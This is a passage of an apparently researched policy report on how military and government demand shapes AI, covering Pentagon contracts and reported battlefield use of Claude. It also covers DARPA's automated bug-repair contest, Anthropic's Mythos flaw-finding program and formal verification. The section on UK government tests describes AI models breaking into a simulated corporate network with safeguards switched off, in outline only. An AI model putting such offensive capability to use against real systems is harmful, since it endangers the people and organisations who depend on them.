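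The prize is small compared with these companies' revenue, so they probably cared more about later contracts or the Pentagon's goodwill. Anthropic's bid is the most revealing, because at about the same time the company was refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. It was apparently willing to help command armed drones as long as a person chose the targets. The contest shows that military demand can draw developers into a new application. It is much weaker evidence that anyone trained a model differently, since OpenAI's part was to turn spoken orders into instructions for machines, which commercial models can already do.

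### Offensive cyber

Commercial demand for hacking skill is much stronger than commercial demand for weapons. Software companies need to find flaws in their own products before someone else does, and banks pay outside specialists to try to break into their systems. A developer that improves a model for these customers also makes it more useful to a military hacker. Governments differ mainly in wanting access without the owner's permission and wanting to keep that access secret.

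Few contracts for offensive AI are public. The clearest example involves Twenty, a Virginia startup that sells AI for offensive cyber operations but is not a frontier developer. Forbes reported in November 2025 that Twenty had received a contract worth up to $12.6 million from U.S. Cyber Command and a $240,000 research contract from the Navy. Cyber Command also has a training agreement with OpenAI, but its public entry does not indicate any offensive purpose. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with frontier developers also mention cybersecurity, and an OpenAI spokesperson emphasized defense when The Intercept asked about the company's contract.

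Funding certainly exceeds what these contracts suggest. The 2025 reconciliation law included $1 billion for offensive cyber operations, mostly without public detail on who would receive it. Agencies classify much of this work, so the short list of contracts is weak evidence that frontier developers have little part in it.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the hardest customer to classify, because it both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. The NSA reportedly started using Anthropic's Mythos shortly before a contract dispute in May. The White House chief of staff then overruled the Pentagon so that the agency could keep its contract with Anthropic, according to news stories cited by The Cipher Brief. The revised contract reportedly dropped the "any lawful use" wording and restricted the processing of Americans' data. If so, an agency that badly wanted a capable model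 accepted limits that the Pentagon had called intolerable. The reports don't show whether the NSA uses the model for attack, defense or both.

### Reported use in operations

The best-known operational use of a frontier model is in the 2026 war with Iran. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that U.S. Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude for purposes including "target identification", even though Hegseth had just banned it. The Intercept repeats this report but adds no evidence. The military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war, which fits the Journal's account but could describe many products.

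Claude therefore probably played some part in the campaign, but how large a part is unclear. "Target identification" could mean that the model proposed sites to bomb, or that it summarized reports about sites analysts had already chosen, which would be closer to ordinary document work.

Less is known about individual strikes. Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a role in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, and he said he did not know. His answer is plausible because Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. For the same reason, Anthropic can't learn from such a failure unless the Pentagon tells it what happened.

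The claim that Claude was used in the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January also comes from media reports, and there is no public account of what the model did.

The New York Times reported in August on fully autonomous drones that rely on machine-learning software and Nvidia chips, according to The Intercept. This software is a different technology from a language model, and the drones show that a weapon can become more autonomous without help from a frontier developer.

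If right, these reports suggest that the armed forces could use existing models in a war without waiting for new ones. Anthropic had customized Claude Gov for national security work, but it did not mention targeting in its description of the changes.

### Does military demand change what developers build?

Critics of military demand can argue that it diverts scarce people. If a developer received the full $100 million a year that a 2025 agreement allows and spent it all on engineers who cost $1 million each, it could pay for 100 of them. They would be a small part of a large company's staff, but defensive work could suffer if they included many of its best security researchers. Classified deployments also need engineers with security clearances, who are especially scarce.

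Military demand may also normalize dangerous work. Once staff have helped with one military system, the next request will probably seem less unusual, even if it goes further. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and in 2025 Google dropped its own ban on using AI for weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Both changes came before the Pentagon's awards in July 2025, so the awards did not cause them, but the companies may have been preparing to compete for such work.

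The opposing argument is that the armed forces merely apply skills that developers built for other customers. Coding agents, document analysis and the ability to find software flaws all have large commercial markets, and under its 30-day rule the Pentagon asks for whatever the public gets. On present evidence, this better explains how frontier models became useful to the military. Normalization remains a concern, however, because a company can become more willing to help with weapons without changing the model it trains. Military demand also plainly steers the development of autonomous drones, though at companies other than the frontier developers.

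Developers could settle much of this by publishing internal records of how many researchers work on military training data and what those people did before, which would show whether security or safety teams had lost staff. Testing models on tasks with no commercial value, such as matching weapons to targets, would also help. If models improved at these tasks no faster than at similar civilian planning problems, the skill would probably be a by-product of general progress. Faster improvement on the military tasks, especially soon after a developer received Pentagon test data, would suggest that military demand was steering development.

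Anthropic's exclusion allows a comparison between its models and its rivals' that requires less cooperation from the companies. The rivals now get feedback from classified work, which Anthropic has mostly lost. If Claude keeps pace with their models in commercial coding but falls behind on military tasks, Pentagon demand is probably the reason. The NSA still uses Anthropic's models, which complicates the comparison for hacking and intelligence analysis, but much less for battle planning and weapons.

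## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and demand for defensive security

DARPA has deliberately asked for an AI capability that lowers risk. From 2023 to 2025, it ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, a civilian health research agency. Entrants had to build systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help.

Hospitals, banks and utilities depend on open-source software, but volunteers with little money for security tools maintain much of it. Commercial demand for repairing it is therefore weaker than its importance suggests, so government money could make more difference here than it does for coding agents in general.

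### The task and the rules

Suppose a program sets aside memory for an image 1,000 pixels wide and never checks the width listed in the file. If the image is 5,000 pixels wide, the program writes past the end of that memory, which may crash it or let an attacker take control. To prove the flaw exists, a system must produce a file that causes the crash. To repair the flaw, it must add the missing check without making the program reject ordinary images.

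The AI Cyber Challenge used real programs, unlike a similar DARPA contest from 2014 to 2016, which used simplified programs in an artificial environment. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study based on the competition's full database, describes a final in which seven systems ran for about 143 hours on code from 24 projects. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to one. The researchers include members of three finalist teams and of the company that organized the contest, but they report the systems' failures in detail.

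The organizers planted most of the flaws, modeling them on old ones but writing them from scratch so that a language model could not have memorized the answers. They also knew how many flaws they had planted, so they could measure what the systems missed, which nobody can do with ordinary software.

A working repair earned up to 6 points, while proving a flaw earned at most 2. Teams could also earn points by judging whether an outside bug report was correct and by matching each repair to the right flaw. Late answers earned as little as half the points, and a team that submitted too many wrong answers lost part of its score. In the semifinal, a team had to prove a flaw before it could get credit for repairing it. This hurt systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them, so the organizers dropped the rule in the final.

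DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million, including $2 million for each of the seven finalists. To accept a prize and compete in the final, a team had to agree to release its system as open source. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final. During the final, each team could spend up to $50,000 on models and $85,000 on cloud computing.

### Results

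| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The semifinal used five programs, including the Linux kernel, and the one real flaw found, as opposed to those planted for the contest, was in the database software SQLite. In the final, the systems analyzed 54 million lines of code. Teams found 54 planted flaws and repaired 80 percent of them, or 68 percent of all the flaws planted. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) at one point mistakenly gives 68 percent as the share of identified flaws that teams repaired.

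The teams also repaired 11 of the 18 real flaws. All 11 were in Java programs, and CyberScoop reported that the systems repaired none of the six real flaws in C, a language in which memory errors are common. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them repaired.

DARPA's best-known figure, an average cost of $152 per task, understates the cost of repairing a flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful proof, repair, report assessment or match as a task and gives total spending of $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes, far more than the number of flaws. The average may include more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw that one team's failing system produced. Dividing the total by the 54 planted and real flaws that DARPA said the teams repaired gives about $6,600 each. A single system would cost less, because the seven teams were repeating one another's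 work, but DARPA's comparison of the $152 with the rewards companies pay for newly discovered flaws is still misleading.

Team Atlanta, a group from Samsung Research, Georgia Tech and two Korean universities, won $4 million. The security company Trail of Bits came second and won $3 million (Trail of Bits, 2025), and Theori came third with $1.5 million. Team Atlanta scored 393 points to Trail of Bits' 219, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the score gaps to reliability. The rules forbade human intervention, so a crashed system stayed down. Testing one program, a tool for inspecting network traffic, required about a terabyte of disk space, which probably disabled two of the leading teams' systems.

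### How the winning system worked

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, combined language models with conventional program analysis, mainly fuzzing. Fuzzing runs a program repeatedly on slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. It is fast, but random changes rarely produce valid inputs for strict file formats. When Zhang and colleagues later tried ordinary fuzzing on the planted flaws, it found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where formats tend to be more complicated.

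Language models helped with file formats. For example, one planted flaw in a PDF reader could be reached only through compressed data. Random changes to compressed data usually just corrupt it, but a model can write a short script that creates the harmful content and then compresses it.

In Atlantis, models read the code and wrote scripts to give the fuzzers better starting inputs. Other models worked with code-scanning tools to list suspicious places in the code. For each place, one AI agent looked for an input that would reach it, and another tried to modify that input to cause a crash. The agents gave the fuzzers inputs that had almost worked, and the fuzzers passed back inputs that had reached suspicious code without crashing it.

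Eight repair agents of different designs then tried to fix each proven flaw, and Atlantis stopped when one succeeded. To test a repair, Atlantis rebuilt the program, checked that the crash no longer happened and ran the project's own tests. It also used a language model to assess whether the repair dealt with the cause.

These checks missed many wrong repairs. About 16 percent of Team Atlanta's repairs were wrong. In later laboratory tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, experts read the 53 repairs that had passed every automatic check and found that 20 were wrong. One repair to an image program stopped the crash but produced the wrong colors along the edges. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the repair part of Atlantis, notes that the organizers checked submitted repairs by hand after the competition. Maintainers would also have to check repairs by hand.

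### What the competition changed

DARPA's competition steered 42 teams into building complete repair systems and produced seven that anyone can use. Some of the university research would have happened anyway, but a laboratory has little reason to spend two years making a system run for six days without human help unless someone rewards it.

There is little sign that DARPA influenced the frontier developers. Nearly all the teams used commercial models as they were. Two teams fine-tuned open-weight models, and only one of them used its fine-tuned model in the final. Zhang and colleagues explain that fine-tuning was expensive and uncertain, while giving a commercial model better instructions was a safer way to earn points. DARPA's demand therefore affected only the software around the model, as with many military requests handled by an integrator. In the final, the teams used $82,000 worth of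 model credits, less than OpenAI now earns in a minute, and the developers had donated them.

The developers also provided technical support, so their staff could have learned where the models failed and trained later ones to do better. None of the three companies appears to have described a training decision that resulted from the competition.

Even the specialized software may have mattered less than the scores suggest. In the laboratory tests, Claude Code correctly repaired 33 of the 63 planted flaws for about $120 in model fees, though its job was easier because the researchers gave it a proof of each flaw and three attempts. They estimate that a system reliably combining ordinary fuzzing with a simple repair agent would have finished in the top three.

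### Adoption since 2025

Four teams released their systems on the day of the results, and the other three agreed to release theirs later. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that built their technology into software used in critical infrastructure. Andrew Carney, who ran the program, said people in the field had gone from "AI skeptics to advocates and adopters", but neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues say how many projects use the systems.

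Probably few open-source maintainers use the finalists' systems. The finalists ran them on clusters of cloud machines with budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, while a volunteer needs something cheap that runs on one computer. Maintainers would also have to pay for model access, connect the system to their own tests and decide how to handle its repairs. Georgia Tech's OSS-CRS project is meant to make this easier by giving the systems a common platform.

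Maintainers have since received a great deal of AI help with security, but the best-documented part of it came from a general model.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a flaw in video software in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

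Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, more than three times DARPA's prize money, although providing that use costs the company less than the list price. Anthropic later added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

By late May, the initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Volunteer projects had more trouble keeping up. According to Anthropic's May 2026 update, open-source maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported to them, or 14 percent, and some had asked it to slow down. The figure was early, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but Anthropic acknowledged a shortage of people to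 check and repair flaws.

Anthropic attributes the model's security skill to its general ability to write code and reason. The company is in a position to know, but it has not published its training data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has reached a similar view. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees skill at cyberattacks as a by-product of progress in programming and autonomy. Businesses pay heavily for both, so models would probably have become good at finding software flaws even if DARPA had never held a competition.

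### The December 2026 tests

AISI's tests show how quickly AI models have improved at attacking computer networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

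On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs but took almost three times as long.

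AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A real attack on a well-run company would be harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation on real systems, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the "Hard" tasks, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. Even so, in under eight months models went from sometimes beating a weak network to always beating a fairly strong one, though no public contract called for it.

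### Does paying for repair favor defense?

A system that repairs software flaws usually has to find them first, and proof of a flaw can help an attacker begin developing an attack. Turning a crash into control of a computer takes more work, but an attacker could use Atlantis to find flaws without using it to repair them. Because DARPA required open-source release, attackers can download the systems as easily as volunteers can. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that the systems' ability to repair flaws outweighs it.

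Their argument is stronger when repair is the bottleneck. Suppose models find 40 serious flaws a month in a program whose maintainers can repair 10. Finding 80 a month would not lead to any more repairs, and would leave a longer list of flaws for someone to steal or rediscover. Doubling the repair rate would fix 10 more flaws a month. In 2023, DARPA chose to give repairs up to three times as many points as proofs, and the Glasswing figures suggest that this was the right priority.

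A patch protects users only once they install it. Releasing one can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed and then attack users who have not updated. Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers, who lose little if an AI agent breaks something. A hospital, for example, cannot let an agent install a patch that might shut down its records system.

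Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that software makers were then releasing fixes at record rates and that attacks had not risen to match. The Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in October, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). For a while, defenders seemed to be getting more out of AI than attackers.

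Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by late November the NCSC was seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, using cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access, along with software designed for authorized security testing. The use of this testing software supports the worry that defensive tools help attackers, though the tools were not DARPA's. Better automatic repair would not have stopped many of these attacks, because the victims had left known weaknesses open.

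Restricting access to a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, gives defenders a head start over attackers, but it may be short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview in AISI's tests, and AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by less in early 2026.

Paying for software repair probably favors defense, but paying for a repair system favors it less than paying for finished repairs that users install. Governments that also buy offensive tools have another reason to specify what they are funding, since money for "cybersecurity" in general can go to offense or defense.

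### A prize compared with a purchase

In 2023, nobody knew whether language models could repair real software, so DARPA could not have written a sensible contract for a product that did. With a prize, it could set a target, let 42 teams try different methods and pay the largest sums only to those that did best. Because the scoring was public, anyone could also see what DARPA wanted, including companies that never entered, whereas the Pentagon's agreements with frontier developers are classified and don't offer that visibility.

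The weakness of a prize is that it pays the winner only once, whereas an ordinary customer may pay again next year if the product improves. DARPA was not going to run Atlantis on its own software every day, and the volunteers who might have done so had made no commitment to it. Teams had a strong reason to make their systems keep running for six days and much less reason to make them cheap enough for a volunteer to use. DARPA had set aside only $1.4 million, about 5 percent of the original prize total, for getting the systems into use.

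An agency could combine the two by holding a prize first and then paying for results, somewhat like an advance market commitment. It might offer maintainers a fixed amount for each serious flaw they repair, whichever AI tool they use. At an illustrative $5,000 each, repairing the 455 flaws that Anthropic had reported and maintainers had not yet fixed as of May would have cost about $2.3 million, less than DARPA's second prize. Funding would not immediately increase the number of people who know an old program well, and the agency would need a way to reject repairs like the one that spoiled the image colors. But the payments would support repair, the work now in shortest supply, and give developers a reason to make models whose repairs overworked volunteers can trust.

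## Formal methods and the market for provably secure software

Repairing flaws one at a time leaves users exposed to flaws nobody has found yet. Formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that software meets its specification, can rule out whole classes of flaws before anyone uses a program. The US military has wanted software verified this way since the 1970s but has rarely bought much of it.

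### What a proof guarantees

Suppose a drone's software needs to know the size of a steering error, regardless of its direction. The specification requires that, for any whole number x, the result be zero or more and equal either x or −x. The one-line program returns −x if x is below zero and x otherwise.

A proof covers every input to a program, including those that tests may miss. For example, a program that computes the absolute value of x might return x when x is zero or more and −x when x is negative. With the 32-bit integers many computers use, which run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, this fails for the lowest number. It has no positive counterpart, and on most machines negating it gives the same negative number back. A random test would hit this case about once in 4.3 billion tries, but a proof checker (software that verifies every step of a proof) would reject a proof that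 overlooked it. The programmer must either handle that input separately or prove that it never occurs.

A proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is adequate. If the programmer had required only that the result be zero or more, a program that always returned zero would pass. The proof also assumes that the chip works correctly, and usually that the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, does too. In 2011, the researcher John Regehr reported finding 325 bugs in C compilers through random testing. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that these were in a part of the compiler the proof didn't cover and in the proof's model of the hardware.

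### The Orange Book

In the 1960s, computers began to serve many users at once, and the armed forces wanted to store secrets on machines shared with people who lacked the right clearance. A 1972 panel estimated that the lack of computers that could do this securely cost the Air Force $100 million a year. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) points out that the panel expected the government to publish specifications and suppliers to build to them, and hardly considered that computer companies had other customers.

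By the time the Pentagon published its security criteria, known as the Orange Book, in 1983, it had decided to evaluate commercial products. The Orange Book set grades from D up to A1. A C2 system had to control who could open which files and keep records of use. From B1 up, the system itself had to enforce military classifications. A1 also required formal verification of the design against a mathematical model of security.

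Even A1 did not require a proof that the code matched the design. Early drafts had a higher grade that required one, but specialists could verify only two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 of them, according to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997). At that rate, one specialist would need 7 to 20 years to verify a 10,000-line security kernel, the part of an operating system that enforces the rules. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built automatic theorem provers, called a proof of the design alone a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI, thought proving the design first was sensible. He reasoned that proving the code correct is useless if the design is wrong, and that vendors would have moved on to a new version before anyone finished.

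Few products reached A1, the top grade. Lipner's table lists 76 evaluations from 1984 through 1998, including repeats for new versions of the same product. Four were at A1 and 60 were at C2 or B1. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first A1 system, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a newer version, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would expand the market by at most 5 percent compared with the grade below, so the company dropped the formal work.

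Digital Equipment went further, spending most of the 1980s on a system meant for A1 and testing it successfully with outside users before canceling it in 1990. Lipner was the manager responsible, so his later account of the Orange Book is partly a defense of his own decision. But the product had obvious problems. It was a shared system when customers were moving to individual workstations, it did not support Ethernet, and export controls would have blocked many foreign sales.

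Agencies made the problem worse by asking for high security and then not insisting on it. One person in the industry told MacKenzie and Pottinger that requests for proposals implied strong requirements, "and then they would be waived, watered down". Building and evaluating a secure system took years, so it reached the market expensive and out of date. Agencies bought cheaper, newer products instead, and the low sales kept secure systems expensive.

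A lower requirement worked better because agencies couldn't easily avoid it. A 1987 federal policy directed agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated, and completed evaluations at all grades rose from 4 in 1991 to 17 in 1994. It became hard for agencies to buy a commercial operating system that had not gone through a C2 evaluation. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added the same security features anyway.

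A published requirement is a weak demand signal if agencies waive it when they buy. But enforcing the requirement might not have saved the A1 systems, because the Pentagon had also asked for features that few people wanted. Commercial customers had no use for military classification rules, and in a Navy experiment with secure messaging, a system built on those rules proved almost unusable. By the late 1990s, researchers were finding that evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. Guaranteed sales would have produced more A1 systems, but those systems might not have solved the military's problem.

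### HACMS and the helicopter

DARPA tried again with High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a vehicle software research program that ended in 2017. Before it began, an Australian team had already built seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls what every other program can reach), and proved that its code met its specification. Fisher and colleagues, who managed HACMS, write that seL4 and CompCert were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the program.

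DARPA gave professional attackers six weeks with a small commercial quadcopter and all its documents and source code. They made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer, and then learned to take control of the quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of software using formal methods, according to DARPA (2025). They proved that the quadcopter was free of memory errors and would discard any command that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, among other properties, but did not prove all of the code fully correct. The attackers got another six weeks and full access to the new code, but failed to break in by radio.

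The next test was more realistic, because most military systems contain old software that nobody will rewrite. The researchers ran an unverified camera program in its own compartment on top of seL4 and gave the attackers full administrator control of that compartment. During a flight, the attackers destroyed the camera program but could not affect the flight controls. They did no better against Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots. DARPA later repeated the test with two test pilots aboard the helicopter, and the attackers failed again.

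This is strong evidence, since few real enemies would have the complete source code and a foothold inside the aircraft. But the attackers could not touch the hardware, the researchers assumed the chips worked correctly, and jamming could still have cut off the operator's commands.

The proofs were expensive, but less so than the Orange Book's history suggests. Gernot Heiser, a leader of the seL4 team, compared costs per line of code in a talk (Heiser, 2013).

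| Type of software | Cost per line | Expected faults per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $100–200 | 1–5 |
| Traditional high assurance | $1,000 | No guarantee |
| seL4 | $400 | 0 |

Heiser was promoting his own work, and the zero refers only to departures from the specification. Even so, seL4 cost two to four times as much per line as ordinary software. A buyer of flight controls might accept that gap, but a buyer of office software probably would not. Most of the cost was labor. Fisher and colleagues report that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it took 11, and developing better tools took another nine. About 10,000 lines of code needed 480,000 lines of proof.

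### More demonstrations than orders

Fisher and colleagues hoped that military contracts would require formal proofs. Companies would learn formal methods to win those contracts and then use them in pacemakers and insulin pumps. Orders for the Minuteman missile had done something similar for integrated circuits. But the Air Force ordered many chips, while the Pentagon has mostly paid for more research and demonstrations of formal methods.

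Some of the work did reach military programs. Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for cybersecurity work* reports that the company won a contract to apply HACMS technology to Navy programs. In the presentation *Provable Security*, Shull (2026), the Pentagon official in charge of advanced computing and software, counts more than 20 successful transitions of DARPA's formal methods into acquisition programs. The presentation does not list them or show how many are in service.

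Through its current PROVERS program, DARPA is trying to make proofs usable by ordinary engineers. One obstacle is that engineers have to redo proofs whenever the code or its specification changes, according to ASDNews' *BAE to Aid Secure DoD Software Development* (2024), which reports a $6 million award to BAE Systems. In 2025, Collins Aerospace ran its software for coordinating drones on seL4 in a simulated surveillance mission (Collins Aerospace, 2025). seL4 could isolate the unmodified drone software from other programs, but there was no proof that the software would fly the mission correctly.

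TRACTOR, another DARPA program, aims for a weaker guarantee across much more code. It is developing tools to translate old C programs into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most code that could cause memory errors. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) attributes roughly 70 percent of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems to such errors. Wallach, who manages TRACTOR, cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines by hand would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. DARPA gave one team from four universities $5 million (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*).

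Commercial AI may be overtaking part of TRACTOR. Wallach shows Google's Gemini translating a short C program with a dangerous password check into safe Rust on request. He argues that TRACTOR is still useful because the hard part is showing that a translation behaves like the original. Old programs often have poor tests and no specification beyond the code, and their owners will not switch without evidence. By early 2026, the six teams had been tested only on small programs written for the tests, so it was too soon to judge their solutions to this problem.

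The Pentagon is still working out how to buy formal proofs of software security. The Senate Armed Services Committee has ordered a strategy for bringing DARPA's formal methods into regular use, and DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes two-year projects, funded jointly with the armed services, to measure the cost and effort of applying them to real military platforms. Shull proposes five levels of assurance, each with something a contractor could deliver. The lowest is an automatically produced description of a system's structure, the third is a certificate of memory safety, and the highest is a full specification with proofs of security against defined threats.

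These levels improve on the Orange Book because a program can buy as much assurance as it needs without also buying military classification features. But in May 2026, more than 40 years after the Orange Book, Shull was still asking companies how the government should write such requirements and "know if the work is successful". He also listed the lack of clear guidance that rewards adoption as one obstacle. A company deciding whether to hire verification engineers would see much official interest but few orders.

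### AI-written proofs

AI models now write very large machine-checked proofs. Developers built up this skill mainly for mathematics, often in a language called Lean, but it carries over to software. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using many copies of Claude Code in parallel to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. The resulting proof development is 1.6 million lines in Rocq, another proof language, more than three times as long as the seL4 proof.

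Nobody needs to read most of those lines, because Rocq checks them. The agents could even change the specifications of individual functions, since a mistake that made two parts of the kernel conflict would cause Rocq to reject the main theorem. People still have to check that the main theorem is the right one.

AI could make formal verification much less expensive. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that the cost of assurance fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40 when AI agents wrote and proved security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. The same reduction would cut the 11 person-years of proof work on seL4 to between three and seven person-months. That may be too optimistic for a kernel, which is unusually hard to verify, but even a fivefold reduction would remove 80 percent of the labor. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, models working without help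 produced verified translations of 97 percent of 1,276 statements from a textbook. The company estimates that the verification alone would have taken people 2.5 years of work, though textbook material is easier than most working software.

Military demand probably had little to do with AI's progress in software verification. DARPA funded early work on using AI to write and maintain proofs, but *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) finds that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex get better results than the specialized systems that researchers had built. This skill, like finding software flaws, seems to come mostly from general progress in coding and reasoning.

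Commercial buyers are also appearing without the Pentagon's help. Slides from Lean (2026) describe a privacy tool at Amazon that rests on more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof and generates some kinds of random noise over twice as fast as a rival library. Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library in Rust and verifying it in Lean. These projects weaken the case that the government has to create the market, but they also mean a company selling proofs to the Pentagon would have other customers, which Honeywell mostly lacked.

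Making proofs easier to produce doesn't prevent bugs in the parts of a system they don't cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a researcher ran a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, 105 million times on altered inputs. The test found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program depends on. Writing the specification also remains hard, and AI can produce a bad one as quickly as a good one. Collins Aerospace (2026) proposes having language models write data format specifications, because people can inspect these more easily than the code.

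### Would cheaper proofs create a lasting market?

AI could break much of the cycle that ruined the A1 systems. If proofs cost little and agents can update them with each release, a verified product need not be much more expensive or out of date than its competitors, and officials have less reason to waive the requirement. Evaluation could also be faster because an agency can rerun a proof checker itself, although it still needs someone who understands the specification well enough to say whether it covers the right threats.

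Pentagon demand would add most where commercial demand is weak, especially for old weapons software that no other customer owns. Fisher and colleagues advised against verifying existing code because it is harder than writing code and its proof together. AI may now make verifying existing code affordable, but a contractor has little reason to try unless it gets paid for the result. The Pentagon could start with Shull's third level. It could require a memory safety certificate in new contracts, pay for the same work on selected older systems, and refuse delivery without the certificate.

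## Testing and human-judgment rules as demand for predictable AI

Nobody can write a complete specification for a model that answers any question in English, so nobody can prove that it always behaves correctly. The Pentagon relies instead on testing and on rules about human judgment, and these rules may be the best reason to hope that military buying makes AI safer. Commanders want a weapon to hit only its intended target, because a mistake may kill their own troops. Armed forces therefore require reliability in their rules and refuse weapons that fail the tests, and developers make their AI more reliable to win the sale. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the main rule, trusts the military to prioritize reliability in its weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

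Commanders surely want predictable AI. It is less clear whether the testing and human-judgment rules cover frontier models, whether officials enforce them, or whether any developer has changed a model in response.

### Directive 3000.09

The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose its own targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, with no more input from a person. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find and track them. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

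The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every attack, though many people believe it does one or the other. Horowitz (2025), whose office rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it intentionally makes no mention of a "human in the loop". A Pentagon official repeated the mistake in June 2026, telling NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

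Horowitz's example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980. When more missiles are coming in than a sailor can track, the sailor can switch the gun to an automatic mode. The sailor exercises judgment by switching modes and does not approve each shot. Horowitz thinks a future missile that looks for its own target after launch could also comply with the human-judgment rules, even if nobody could call it back, because a commander would have authorized the attack and an operator would have fired the missile. He expects an autonomous tank to be much harder to get right, since it would face more varied targets and situations.

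The testing requirements give developers a clearer target than the word "appropriate," which is too flexible. A weapon has to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. It has to finish an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or ask an operator. Testers must look for unexpected behavior and check that critical safety features still work after later changes.

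Reliability in this sense includes attacking when ordered. The directive counts any loss of intended function as a failure, and it states that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets". A weapon that often does not fire when ordered may be safer for civilians, but the Pentagon would still call it unreliable.

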